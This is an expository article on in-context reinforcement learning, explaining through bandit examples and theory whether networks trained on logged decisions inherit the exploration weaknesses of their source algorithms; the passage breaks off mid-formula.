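# Do in-context learners inherit the exploration flaws of the algorithms they were trained on?

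## Exploration, and models that learn from their context

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Most such systems learn by adjusting the weights of a neural network, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. But some trained networks get better at a new task while their weights stay fixed. Before each decision, the network takes in a record of its observations, actions and rewards so far, called its context, and its choices improve as the record grows. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea to 2016 and the name, in-context reinforcement learning, to 2022.

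Any trial-and-error learner has to explore, which means taking some actions with uncertain results to find out how much reward they give. In an ordinary algorithm, a programmer writes the exploration rule. A network that learns in context acquires its rule during training, often from logs of an older algorithm. That older algorithm (the source algorithm) may explore too little, too much or in the wrong places, and the network trained on its logs (the student) may or may not end up with the same flaws. To tell whether it has, we need a fairly exact definition of good exploration, which is simplest to give for the bandit problem.

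### The bandit problem

William Thompson introduced the problem in 1933 with medical trials in mind, where a doctor must treat the next patient while still learning which of two treatments works better. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. In each of $n$ rounds, a learner picks one of $k$ options, called arms, and receives a random reward from it. The number of rounds is called the horizon. The learner does not know the arms' average rewards, and it never sees what the arms it didn't pick would have given.

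*Bandit Algorithms*, by Lattimore and Szepesvári, gives the example of a player who has pulled each of two levers five times and has ten pulls left. The left lever has averaged $4 and the right one $2. The left lever looks better, but five pulls is a small sample, and each further pull of the right lever to check probably costs money. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains that the learner's own decisions determine which rewards it observes, so collecting information competes with earning reward. Researchers call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

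The usual measure of success is regret, the expected reward lost by not choosing the best arm from the start. If arm $a$ pays $\mu_a$ on average and the learner receives $X_t$ in round $t$, then

$$R_n = n \max_a \mu_a - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} X_t\right].$$

If a learner settles permanently on the wrong arm, its regret grows in proportion to $n$. A good learner's regret grows more slowly. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that, for broad families of rewards, regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of $n$, and that some strategies achieve this rate.

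Regret depends on which bandit the learner faces. One way to get a single number is to average regret over a prior, which gives the probability of each possible bandit before play begins. Much of what follows depends on this prior, because the student's training tasks play the same role.

### Four ways to choose an arm

A greedy learner always picks the arm with the highest estimated reward, which can go wrong very early. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, consider three arms that give a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and a learner that starts with an estimate of 0.5 for each. Suppose it tries the worst arm first and gets a reward twice. Its estimate for that arm rises well above 0.5 and moves towards the true value of 0.7 with more pulls, while the other estimates stay at 0.5, so it may well never try the two better arms. Settling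 on the arm that looks best before trying the others enough is called over-exploitation. A common fix, ε-greedy, picks a random arm in a small fraction ε of rounds, but in those rounds it is as likely to pick an arm that is almost certainly bad as one that might be good.

Upper confidence bound (UCB) rules add a bonus for uncertainty. The best-known version is UCB1, from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. It tries each arm once and from then on picks the arm with the highest value of

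$$\bar{x}_j + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_j}},$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the average reward from arm $j$ so far, $n_j$ is the number of times the learner has pulled it, and $t$ is the total number of pulls. After 100 pulls, an arm with 4 of them gets a bonus of about 1.52 and an arm with 96 gets 0.31. The neglected arm therefore gets another try unless its average is lower by more than 1.2. Auer and colleagues proved that for rewards between 0 and 1 the regret of UCB1 grows only logarithmically, at every horizon and without any prior knowledge of the arms.

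Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, starts with a prior. After each reward, the learner updates its belief about the arms by Bayes' rule to get a posterior. It then draws one possible world at random from the posterior and picks the arm that would be best in that world. It therefore plays each arm with the probability that the arm is the best one, given the evidence. Russo and colleagues give an example in which one arm has paid 600 times in 1,000 pulls, another 400 times in 1,000, and a third 2 times in 5. Thompson sampling picks them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The second and third arms have the same average, but only the third has been pulled so few times that it could still plausibly be the best.

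Bayes-optimal exploration is the strategy with the highest expected total reward, given a prior and a horizon. It treats the learner's belief as part of the situation. Each pull brings a reward and also changes the belief, and a better belief is worth something in the rounds that remain. If $V_m(b)$ is the most that a learner with belief $b$ can expect from $m$ more rounds, then

$$V_m(b) = \max_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_a + V_{m-1}(b') \mid b \,\right], \qquad V_0 = 0,$$

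where $r_a$ is the reward from arm $a$ and $b'$ is the belief after seeing it. One solves this backwards, starting from the last round. The trouble is the number of possible beliefs. For five arms with yes-or-no rewards and only 50 rounds, Lattimore and Szepesvári put it at about $10^{11}$. When the arms are independent and later rewards count for less by a constant factor per round, a theorem of John Gittins cuts the problem down to one number per arm, the Gittins index. Outside such special cases an exact solution is usually out of reach.

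Thompson sampling and Bayes-optimal exploration both start from a prior and update it by Bayes' rule, but they use the resulting belief differently. Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025), in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, stress that Thompson sampling never plans, but draws a single sample from the belief and acts greedily on it. It assigns no value to the information a pull might provide and does not account for how many rounds are left.

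### Ten rounds with two arms

A 10-round game illustrates the difference with numbers. Arm A always pays 0.6. With probability 0.4, arm B pays 1 in every round of the game, and otherwise it pays 0 in every round. The learner does not know which kind of B it has, but one pull of B reveals this.

| Strategy | Total if B pays 1 | Total if B pays 0 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
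| Thompson sampling | 9.40 | 5.40 | 7.00 |
| Bayes-optimal plan | 10.00 | 5.40 | 7.24 |
| Full knowledge of B | 10.00 | 6.00 | 7.60 |

Before the learner has tried B, B's expected reward is 0.4 per round, which is less than A's 0.6. A greedy learner therefore chooses A in every round and collects $10 \times 0.6 = 6.00$. A learner with full knowledge would choose B when B gives the higher reward and A otherwise, collecting $0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 6 = 7.60$ on average.

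The Bayes-optimal plan is to try B in the first round, keep it if it pays, and go back to A if it does not:

$$0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times (0 + 9 \times 0.6) = 4.00 + 3.24 = 7.24.$$

Until it has tried B, Thompson sampling has a 0.4 chance each round of drawing the world in which B pays, and it tries B only when it draws that world. Otherwise it pulls A and learns nothing, so the odds are the same in the next round. If B in fact pays 1, each round of delay loses 0.4. The expected delay within ten rounds is $0.6 + 0.6^2 + \dots + 0.6^{10} \approx 1.49$ rounds, so the expected loss is about 0.60 and the expected total is 9.40. If B pays 0, the one wasted pull loses 0.6 and happens within the ten rounds with probability $1 - 0.6^{10} \approx 0.994$, which leaves an expected total of 5.40. The average is $0.4 \times 9.40 + 0.6 \times 5.40 = 7.00$. Nearly all of the gap to 7.24 comes from the delay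 in trying B when B is good.

UCB1 does worse than either here, with an expected total of 6.04. Its formula allows for noisy rewards, so it keeps testing both arms even after a single pull of B has revealed B's reward. It pulls B three times in ten even when B gives no reward. The comparison is unfair because UCB1 has no access to the prior, but it shows how much a prior can help.

Whether B is worth trying also depends on how many rounds remain. With $m$ rounds left and B still untried, the expected total reward is $0.4m + 0.36(m-1)$ for trying B and $0.6m$ for staying on A. With three rounds left, these totals are 1.92 and 1.80, so B is worth a try. With two left, they are 1.16 and 1.20, so the Bayes-optimal choice is to stay on A. Thompson sampling would still try B with probability 0.4. In a two-round game, its expected total reward is 1.14, compared with 1.20 for the greedy strategy.

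For bandit problems like this, with one known and one unknown arm, Lattimore and Szepesvári show that the best policy is either to play the known arm from the start or to play the unknown arm first and at some point switch to the known one for good. Qu and colleagues simulated a noisy version, with one arm's mean fixed at zero and the other's drawn from a bell curve centered on zero. A policy they derived by planning had substantially lower regret than Thompson sampling.

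Thompson sampling works well in long games but can earn less than greedy choice when there are many arms and few rounds. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) tested standard rules on bandits where each arm gave a reward of 1 with a probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With five arms and 10 rounds, Thompson sampling earned 5.7 on average, while greedy choice and an approximate Gittins index both earned 6.6. With 500 rounds, Thompson sampling earned 402.0 and greedy choice 380.6.

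In some problems more time hardly helps, because the informative action is never the best one. Russo and colleagues describe a bandit in which exactly one of $k$ ordinary arms pays 1 and the rest pay 0, plus an extra arm whose small payoff reveals which arm pays 1. A planner pulls the extra arm once and then earns 1 in every round. Thompson sampling never pulls it, because it isn't the best arm in any possible world, and instead tries the ordinary arms one at a time. *VariBAD* (2019) gives a similar example, in which an agent searches a grid for a hidden goal over several attempts. Posterior sampling needs six attempts to match how the Bayes-optimal agent behaves from its second attempt.

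Giving up on the best arm does not prove that a learner explores badly, because the Bayes-optimal strategy can do the same. Qu and colleagues cite a 1974 theorem by Rothschild showing that when later rewards count for less, a Bayes-optimal learner eventually settles on one arm for good, and with positive probability that arm is not the best. Similarly, in the two-round game above, the Bayes-optimal learner passes over B even when B would have given a reward. Whether giving up on an arm is bad exploration depends on the prior and the horizon.

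### Three ways to train an in-context learner

The three main training methods differ in what the network learns to output and in the data they need. All three are meant to produce a network that handles new tasks with its weights fixed.

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, introduced a recipe that is plain imitation. They ran a source algorithm separately on many tasks and saved each run as a learning history, a log that goes from the first clumsy attempts to competence. Then they trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the source's next action from everything earlier in the log. For learning histories numbered $i$, training minimises

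$$-\sum_i \sum_t \log P_\theta\left(a_t^{(i)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(i)}, o_t^{(i)}\right),$$

where $a_t$ is the action that the source took, $h_{t-1}$ the history up to that point, $o_t$ the current observation and $\theta$ the network's weights. The reasoning behind Algorithm Distillation (AD) is that the source improves over the course of each log, so a network can predict its later actions accurately only by working out how it improves. The excerpts in training have to be long enough to show this, which usually means that they span several episodes (complete attempts at the task). AD needs learning histories from many tasks. It needs no correct answers and no access to the tasks while the student trains. Any source will do, and Laskin and colleagues used UCB as well as two algorithms that train neural networks.

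*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which is trained to predict the optimal action instead of the source algorithm's action. Each training example contains a record $D$ of interactions with some task, a situation $s$ in that task, and a label $a^*$, the optimal action there. The network learns to predict the label by minimising $-\log M_\theta(a^* \mid s, D)$, summed over longer and longer portions of the record. The records can come from anywhere: random actions, an expert, or a learning algorithm. The labels are harder to obtain, because whoever supplies them has to know the task. This is easy in a simulated bandit, where the programmer set the payoffs. Where nobody knows the optimal action, Lee and colleagues suggest finding it by running a reliable but possibly slow algorithm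 on each training task. On a new task, the network starts with an empty record, samples each action from the probabilities it outputs, and adds the result to the record.

In the two-arm example, if the source is greedy, every log contains only pulls of A, so AD trains the student to predict A. The DPT label is B in the 40 per cent of tasks where B yields a reward, regardless of what the source did.

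In RL², a method from Duan and colleagues, the network learns from the reward it earns by acting during training, not from logs. It plays a "trial" of several episodes on one task, keeping its memory between episodes, and then starts afresh on another task. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total discounted reward over the whole trial. The name refers to the nesting of one learning process, within the trial, inside another that adjusts the weights. A poor first episode can be worthwhile if what the network learns from it improves the later ones. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, describes the Bayes-optimal trade-off between exploring and exploiting as the implicit goal of this set-up. However, *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that methods of this kind may struggle where exploring takes many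 steps and looks quite unlike exploiting. RL² also needs a supply of tasks that the network can practise on, so it cannot be used where only records exist.

### What the student might be doing

One possible reason a student performs well on new tasks is that it has copied its source, so it makes roughly the same choices, good and bad, that the source would have made in the same context. AD's training loss directly rewards this copying.

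An in-context learner may be sampling from a posterior. Lee and colleagues claim this for DPT and prove it under idealised conditions, but whether real networks do this is still disputed. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) derived two conditions that any posterior sampler must meet and found that trained models consistently violated both.

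An in-context learner may explore Bayes-optimally, or close to it, with the training tasks as its prior, or it may rely on a shortcut that works only on familiar tasks. Moeini and colleagues describe one such shortcut, in which the network identifies which training tasks a new task resembles and acts as if the new task were one of them. They give this as a possible reason why early models trained on reward did poorly on unfamiliar problems.

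The two-arm game separates some of these possibilities. In the first of ten rounds, a copy of a greedy source pulls A, a posterior sampler pulls B 40% of the time, and a Bayes-optimal student always pulls B. If B is still untried with two rounds left, the Bayes-optimal student pulls A, while the posterior sampler still pulls B 40% of the time. Once B's reward is known, all the strategies except a copy of a poor source act alike, so most rounds of most games don't help identify the strategy. If the source was a Thompson sampler, copying it and sampling from a posterior produce the same behavior in every round, and distinguishing them requires a different source or a change to the logs.

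Shortcuts are harder to identify, because a Bayes-optimal learner also relies on its training tasks and does badly when they are unrepresentative. In a relevant experiment by Laskin and colleagues, the better of ten arms were odd-numbered 95 per cent of the time during training and even-numbered 95 per cent of the time in the test. A Bayesian learner with the training tasks as its prior would start with the odd arms, as would a student that had learned only to pull odd arms. After enough poor rewards, the Bayesian learner would switch to the even arms, because its prior gave them a 5 per cent chance of being better, while the student would stay with the odd ones.

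## Theory: what a model learns from logged decisions

AD and DPT both train a network to predict a teacher's action from a context, so the same mathematics applies to both. The teacher is the source algorithm in AD and an expert who knows the optimal action in DPT. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2024) shows that a perfectly trained network gives each action the probability the teacher would have given it, averaged over everything the context leaves out.

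### The teacher's average action

Take one particular context and suppose that it turns up many times in the training data. The teacher's action may differ between occurrences, because the tasks behind them differ or because the teacher acts partly at random. Let $p(a)$ be the fraction of occurrences in which the teacher chose action $a$, and $q(a)$ the probability that the student gives to $a$. The average training loss on this context is

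$$-\sum_a p(a)\log q(a) = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a) + \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

The first sum on the right does not depend on the student. The second is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the fractions in the data. If the teacher chose B in 40 of 100 occurrences, the best prediction is B with probability 0.4. Since the student acts by sampling from its own predictions, it then plays B 40% of the time.

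Lin and colleagues call the resulting rule the reduced algorithm:

$$\overline{\mathrm{Alg}}_E(a \mid D_{t-1}, s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Alg}_E^t(a \mid D_T, M) \,\middle|\, D_{t-1}, s_t\right].$$

On the right, $\mathrm{Alg}_E^t$ is the teacher's probability of choosing $a$ in round $t$. It can depend on the true task $M$ and on the whole log $D_T$, including rounds after $t$. The student's input is only the record so far, $D_{t-1}$, and the current situation $s_t$. The expectation averages over possible tasks and continuations of the log, weighted by their probability given that input. In general, these weights also depend on the algorithm that generated the contexts, which need not be the teacher.

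A real student only approximates this rule. For rewards between −1 and 1, Lin and colleagues proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the expected total rewards of the student and the reduced algorithm over $T$ rounds differ by at most

$$c\,T^2\sqrt{\mathcal{R}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N}T/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\right).$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $n$ is the number of logs and $\mathcal{N}$ measures the richness of the class of possible networks. $\varepsilon$ is the smallest error with which a network in that class can approximate the reduced algorithm. $\mathcal{R}$ measures the mismatch between the reduced algorithm and the one that filled the contexts, and equals 1 when they are the same. The guarantee therefore requires a network that can express the reduced algorithm, enough data and a limited mismatch. To keep the gap fixed, the number of logs has to grow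 roughly with $T^4\mathcal{R}$, so doubling the horizon $T$ requires at least 16 times as many logs.

Lin and colleagues showed by explicit construction that a transformer can closely approximate Thompson sampling and LinUCB, a UCB rule for bandits whose arms share features. The number of layers in their construction grows roughly as the square root of $T$. For UCB-VI, a similar rule for tasks with several states, $2H+8$ layers are enough, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode.

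Whether training finds such weights is a separate question, which Liang and Lai (2026) partly answered in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* for a much simpler network, a single block of linear attention. The network reads a stretch of experience and outputs new parameters for a policy, and training teaches it to match the update that a standard algorithm (SARSA or actor-critic) would have made. They proved that training converges to weights that reproduce the algorithm's update exactly, provided that it starts close enough to those weights and the training tasks are varied enough. Under these conditions, the network again learns the algorithm's own rule, whether or not that rule explores well.

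### Sources that act on the visible history

If the source is an algorithm such as UCB, which decides from the record alone, the student sees everything the source saw, so there is nothing to average over and the reduced algorithm is the source itself. Lin and colleagues conclude that if the source performs poorly, the student cannot be expected to do well, however many logs it trains on. More logs only bring the student closer to the source, including its mistakes. In the two-arm game of the previous section, perfect students of a greedy source, a Thompson sampler and a Bayes-optimal planner therefore earn 6.00, 7.00 and 7.24, the same as their sources.

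Many sources used for AD are neural networks, and their next action depends on their current weights. The logs record actions and rewards but usually not weights, so the student has to average over them:

$$q(a \mid h) = \sum_w P(w \mid h)\,\pi_w(a \mid h),$$

where $h$ is the visible history and $\pi_w$ is how the source acts when its weights are $w$. *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles* (2020) gives a formula of the same form for a student that copies a policy with an unrecorded variable. Chen and colleagues also allow for this case in their definition of a posterior sampler. They call it Bayesian imitation, and the hidden quantity is the stage of training that the source had reached.

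Averaging over a source's runs does not necessarily remove its flaws. For example, a source's random starting weights might make it play one of two arms for the first five rounds, whatever the rewards. A perfect student picks each arm with probability one half in the first round, then repeats its choice four times, because the first five actions within each log are the same. The student's run may differ from any particular run of the source, but over many runs both produce the same sequences of choices equally often, so their expected regret is the same. This holds whenever the hidden weights depend only on chance and on experience included in the context.

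The weights may also reflect experience that is missing from the context. Training excerpts often cover only part of a learning history, and the source may have learned in earlier episodes that arm B is good. Lee and colleagues built a version of AD in which the student predicts actions the source took 100 episodes after the ones in its context. Such a source is a privileged teacher, one that has information about the task that the student cannot see. Averaging over such a teacher can produce a strategy quite unlike the teacher's own.

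### Labels that give the optimal action

DPT deliberately uses a privileged teacher. Averaging the teacher's labels gives the probability that each action is optimal given the context, and Thompson sampling plays each action with that probability. Lee and colleagues proved that DPT is equivalent to Thompson sampling, assuming the network fits its training distribution exactly.

The main step is to work out what a context reveals about the task. In a bandit, by Bayes' rule, the probability of task $\tau$ given a record $D$ of actions $a_j$ and rewards $r_j$ is

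$$P(\tau \mid D) \propto P(\tau)\,\prod_j P(r_j \mid a_j, \tau)\,\prod_j P(a_j \mid D_{j-1}, \tau).$$

The first product is the evidence from the rewards, and the second is the probability that the algorithm filling the context would have chosen those actions. Lee and colleagues call the contexts compliant if the algorithm's choices depend only on the record so far and not on any other knowledge of the task. The second product is then the same for every task and cancels, which leaves the ordinary posterior from the prior and the rewards. A Thompson sampler with the same prior would compute the same posterior.

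Random choice, UCB, Thompson sampling and even greedy choice produce compliant contexts, because they use no information about the task beyond what is in the record. Contexts in which someone has added extra pulls of the best arm are not compliant, because adding them requires knowing which arm is best.

Lee and colleagues proved that contexts from any two compliant algorithms produce the same student, as long as both algorithms can produce the same set of records, and the cancellation also explains why. In the two-arm game, contexts from random pulls and contexts from a Thompson sampler both give a student that scores 7.00. Contexts from a greedy source are compliant too, but they never include a pull of B. A student trained on them would learn to pull B 40% of the time in the first round. After pulling B, it would face a record unlike any in its training data, and the theorem does not cover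 what it would do next.

In tasks with several steps, posterior sampling draws one guess about the task and acts on it until the episode ends. A model that drew a new guess at every step might head for one goal and turn back halfway. Lee and colleagues therefore proved their theorem for a modified DPT, which also reads the states and actions so far in the current episode. During training, the actions it reads are optimal for the true task, so the model learns to choose actions that fit with the earlier ones. During use, it reads its own earlier actions instead, which commits it to one guess for the rest of the episode. In a bandit, an episode is a single step, so the modification changes nothing. For longer tasks, Lee and colleagues describe the ordinary version of DPT as a convenient approximation.

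Because of this equivalence, known regret bounds for posterior sampling also apply to the student. For tasks with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, the student's expected regret is at most of order $C H^{3/2} S\sqrt{AK}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The constant $C$ is an upper limit on how many times more common any task is in the test than in training. If the test includes tasks that never occur in training, no such constant exists and the bound does not apply.

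A bound for linear bandits shows how a student can do better than the algorithm that generated its data. In a linear bandit, each arm has $d$ numerical features, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them. The features are the same in every task but the weights change, so pulling one arm gives information about the others. Lee and colleagues considered contexts from a Thompson sampler that ignores the features and treats the arms as unrelated. The sampler's regret over $K$ rounds has an upper bound of order $\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|K}$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of arms, while the student's bound is of order $d\sqrt{K}$. With 1,000 arms and five features, the factors in front of $\sqrt{K}$ are about 32 and 5. These are upper bounds without their constants, so they don't prove that the student always has lower regret. There is still reason to expect an improvement, because the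 student, unlike the sampler, gets its prior from many tasks in which the arms are related.

The student gains a better prior here, but it still explores by posterior sampling. Optimal-action labels never include an action taken only to gain information, because the labeler already knows which action is best. In the earlier bandit, where an extra arm reveals which other arm gives a reward of 1, the extra arm is never the label, so a perfect DPT student never pulls it.

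The student can also inherit the source's flaws through the labels. When nobody knows the optimal action, a developer may estimate it from the complete log. Lin and colleagues proved that the student still approximates Thompson sampling if these estimates roughly follow the posterior distribution given that log. A simpler estimate is the arm that looks best at the end of the log. In the two-arm game with a greedy source, every log consists of ten pulls of A, so the label is always A and the student again earns 6.00.

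### Self-delusion

In DPT, the privileged teacher supplies only the labels. Ordinary imitation of an expert also puts the expert's actions in the context, which causes a problem that *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls self-delusion.

Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it, and a model learns from records of this. The model correctly predicts that the expert will open each box with probability one half. If the model then chooses a box itself by sampling from this prediction, and opens box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty, because in all its data whoever opened box 1 found a prize there. It would have been just as certain about box 2. The correct probability is still one half, because the model chose without knowing where the prize was, so its choice gives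 no information about what is in the box.

Ortega and colleagues locate the mistake in one factor of Bayes' rule. If $\theta$ is the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ the outcome, a model that treats its own action as if the expert had chosen it computes

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The correct calculation leaves out the middle factor:

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

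The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ comes from the theory of causation and marks an action that someone set from outside, without regard to $\theta$. The two formulas agree for compliant contexts because $P(a \mid \theta)$ is then the same for every $\theta$. This is why compliance protects DPT from self-delusion.

A five-armed bandit shows how strong the effect can be. The best arm gives a reward with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best but acts noisily, choosing it with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1. Ortega and colleagues ran an exact model of this expert for 20 rounds, three times with each formula. With the correct formula, all three runs tried several arms and ended up mostly on the best one. With the other formula, one run settled on the best arm and two on bad ones. One of these two chose the same bad arm in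 19 of 20 rounds, although it gave a reward only five times.

The model kept pulling an arm despite failures because each unrewarded pull doubled the odds it gave to that arm being best rather than some other particular arm. The pull itself multiplied the odds by $0.6/0.1 = 6$, and the missing reward multiplied them by $0.25/0.75 = 1/3$. Without the misleading factor of 6, each failure would have cut the odds to a third of their previous value.

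In the two-arm game, a student can lose reward by imitating a teacher who knows B's value. Suppose the teacher's log is ten pulls of B, each with a reward of 1, in 40% of tasks, and ten pulls of A in the other 60%. A perfect student then pulls B in the first round with probability 0.4. If it pulls A instead, it stays on A for the whole game, because A is always followed by A in the logs, and its total reward is 6.00. It acts as if its first pull had shown B to be worthless, though pulling A gave it no information about B.

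If the student starts with B and B pays 1, it stays there and collects 10. If B pays 0, it is in a situation that never occurs in the logs, because the teacher never pulls a bad B. Assume that it then returns to A and collects $9 \times 0.6 = 5.40$. The expected total is

$$0.4\,(0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 5.40) + 0.6 \times 6.00 = 2.896 + 3.60 \approx 6.50.$$

If the student kept pulling B instead, the total would be $0.4 \times 0.4 \times 10 + 3.60 = 5.20$, which is less than a greedy learner earns.

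| What the student learned from | Chance of B in round 1 | Chance of B after one pull of A | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of a greedy source | 0 | 0 | 6.00 |
| Logs of a teacher who knows B's value | 0.4 | 0 | 6.50 |
| Optimal-action labels, with contexts from random pulls | 0.4 | 0.4 | 7.00 |
| Logs of a Bayes-optimal source | 1 | Does not arise | 7.24 |

The teacher with access to B's value earns 7.60 on average, more than any other source in the table, but its student earns less than a student of the Bayes-optimal source. The teacher never has to explore, so its logs contain no exploration for the student to copy. The students in the second and third rows learn to predict the same actions and differ only in their contexts. B is still the optimal action in 40% of tasks after a random pull of A, but in none after this teacher pulls A.

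*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) reports the same effect in a network trained on records of experts opening a lock with levers. After pulling three levers in a row, the network predicted with near certainty that the lock would open, because an expert would have pulled them only to open it. Fine-tuning the network on its own outputs generally made it more likely to open the lock.

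Ortega and colleagues point out that more data or a larger network does not help, because the student already predicts the expert perfectly. Their remedy, counterfactual teaching, is to let the student act during training and ask the expert at each step what the expert would have done. The contexts then contain the student's own uninformed actions, while the labels still reflect the expert's knowledge. This requires an expert who is available during training. With only a fixed set of logs, the student's action will eventually differ from the logged one, and the log does not record what would have happened next. Ortega and colleagues considered learning from such logs an open problem that requires some assumption about what the expert knew. The effect disappears if the expert has no hidden knowledge, and it is small if the observations soon reveal the task.

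### Limited data and self-generated contexts

A perfect DPT student is the same whichever compliant algorithm filled its contexts, but a student with limited data is not. It learns most accurately on contexts that are common in training, and during use it meets contexts that result from its own choices. Lin and colleagues measure the mismatch by the ratio

$$\mathcal{R} = \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\overline{\mathrm{Alg}}_E(a_t \mid D_{t-1}, s_t)}{\mathrm{Alg}_0(a_t \mid D_{t-1}, s_t)}\right],$$

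where $\mathrm{Alg}_0$ is the algorithm that filled the contexts and the average is over records that the reduced algorithm would produce.

When the contexts in the two-arm game come from random pulls, each round after B's value is revealed doubles the product, because Thompson sampling then always picks the better arm and the random algorithm picks it half the time. The ratio is about 256 for ten rounds and about 262,000 for twenty, and the number of logs needed for the guarantee grows in proportion. This requirement is far too pessimistic for such a simple game, where the student has only a few kinds of situation to learn, but it may be a real obstacle in a complex task. Lin and colleagues suggest adding logs from the expert algorithm or one that resembles it. If half of the logs came from Thompson sampling, the ratio could not exceed 2. They also note that the guarantee covers only tasks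 like those in training. In their early experiments, students did poorly when the rewards shifted or the game lasted longer.

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making*, addressed the mismatch by changing which contexts the student trains on. At first, a fixed algorithm generated the contexts. In a later phase, the current version of the student generated two thirds of them. The labels were optimal actions throughout. They proved a bound in which the mismatch enters as a distance between the training contexts and those the finished student produces, instead of as a product over rounds. The bound is tightest when the student generates all the contexts, but this takes more computing time. Like counterfactual teaching, the method requires running new tasks and labeling them, so it can't be used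 with old logs alone.

Wang and colleagues call the target of this training the "Bayes-optimal decision function". It is optimal at predicting the label, which is not the same as Bayes-optimal exploration. In the two-arm game, this function is Thompson sampling.

The best prediction depends on the loss function. The logarithmic loss used so far leads to posterior sampling. When actions are numbers, such as prices, developers often use squared error instead, which makes the best prediction the average of the optimal actions over the posterior. With absolute error, it is the median. A student that outputs a single average or median no longer acts at random, which can stop it from exploring at all. Wang and colleagues proved that in some linear bandit and pricing problems, the perfect student under squared error has regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whatever the true task.

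A pricing example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. A shop sells either $56 - 7p$ or $36 - 3p$ units a day at price $p$, plus random noise, and the two cases are equally likely at the start. The best price is 4 in the first case and 6 in the second, so the perfect student under squared error charges 5. At that price, expected sales are 21 in both cases, and if the noise is also the same, the student can't learn from sales which case it is in. It continues to give each case a probability of one half and charges 5 forever, losing an expected 7 a day in the first case and 3 in the second. A posterior sampler would charge 4 or 6 on the first day and start to learn which case it is in.

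An imperfect student may escape this trap. If a small error leads it to charge 5.20, expected sales are 19.6 or 20.4, and over many days the difference reveals the true case. Wang and colleagues give a simplified model of this. If the possible tasks number $k$, regret is at most of order

$$\Delta_{\text{exploit}}\,T + \frac{\log k}{\Delta_{\text{explore}}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{exploit}}$ is the reward lost per round through the student's errors and $\Delta_{\text{explore}}$ is how much each round helps to tell the tasks apart. The model assumes that every round is at least somewhat informative, which may not hold in practice. Still, they saw no regret of the linear kind in any of their experiments, and they suggest adding a few random actions where it does occur.

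Limited data can also make a student explore less than its source. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studies plain imitation of a demonstrator whose actions depend only on the current state. A student that matches the observed frequencies gives zero probability to any action missing from the data for that state. The student's own reward is still close to the best achievable from demonstrations alone. But the paper constructs tasks in which, with too few demonstrations, at least half of the possible datasets leave out an action needed to match the demonstrator. Further practice cannot fix this, because the student never tries the missing action.

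Their proofs do not cover students that learn from context, but such students could fail to learn rare exploratory actions for the same reason. Suppose a source tries a neglected arm 1% of the time in a situation that occurs 50 times in the logs. The chance that the logs contain no such try is $0.99^{50}$, about 61%. A student that fitted those logs exactly would never try the arm there, although a network that treats similar situations alike might still learn to. Wagenmaker and colleagues propose training the student on the range of behavior that the demonstrator might plausibly have, given the data. The student then varies its choices more where demonstrations are few and copies closely where they are plentiful. They proved that, in their setting, this student covers the demonstrator's actions and performs no worse than the plain imitator.

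## Comparison case: models trained on reward

A model that perfectly imitates logged actions reproduces the average action of the algorithm that generated them. RL² instead trains a network on the total reward it earns, with no algorithm to imitate. Its ideal result is therefore a different strategy, which makes such networks a useful comparison for models trained on logs.

### Why the ideal solution is Bayes-optimal

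Two years before the paper on self-delusion, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, set out the argument for any network with a memory. Training draws a task $\theta$ from a distribution $P(\theta)$, lets the network play it, and repeats this many times. The average reward over these games estimates

$$J(\pi) = \sum_\theta P(\theta)\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t \,\middle|\, \theta, \pi\right],$$

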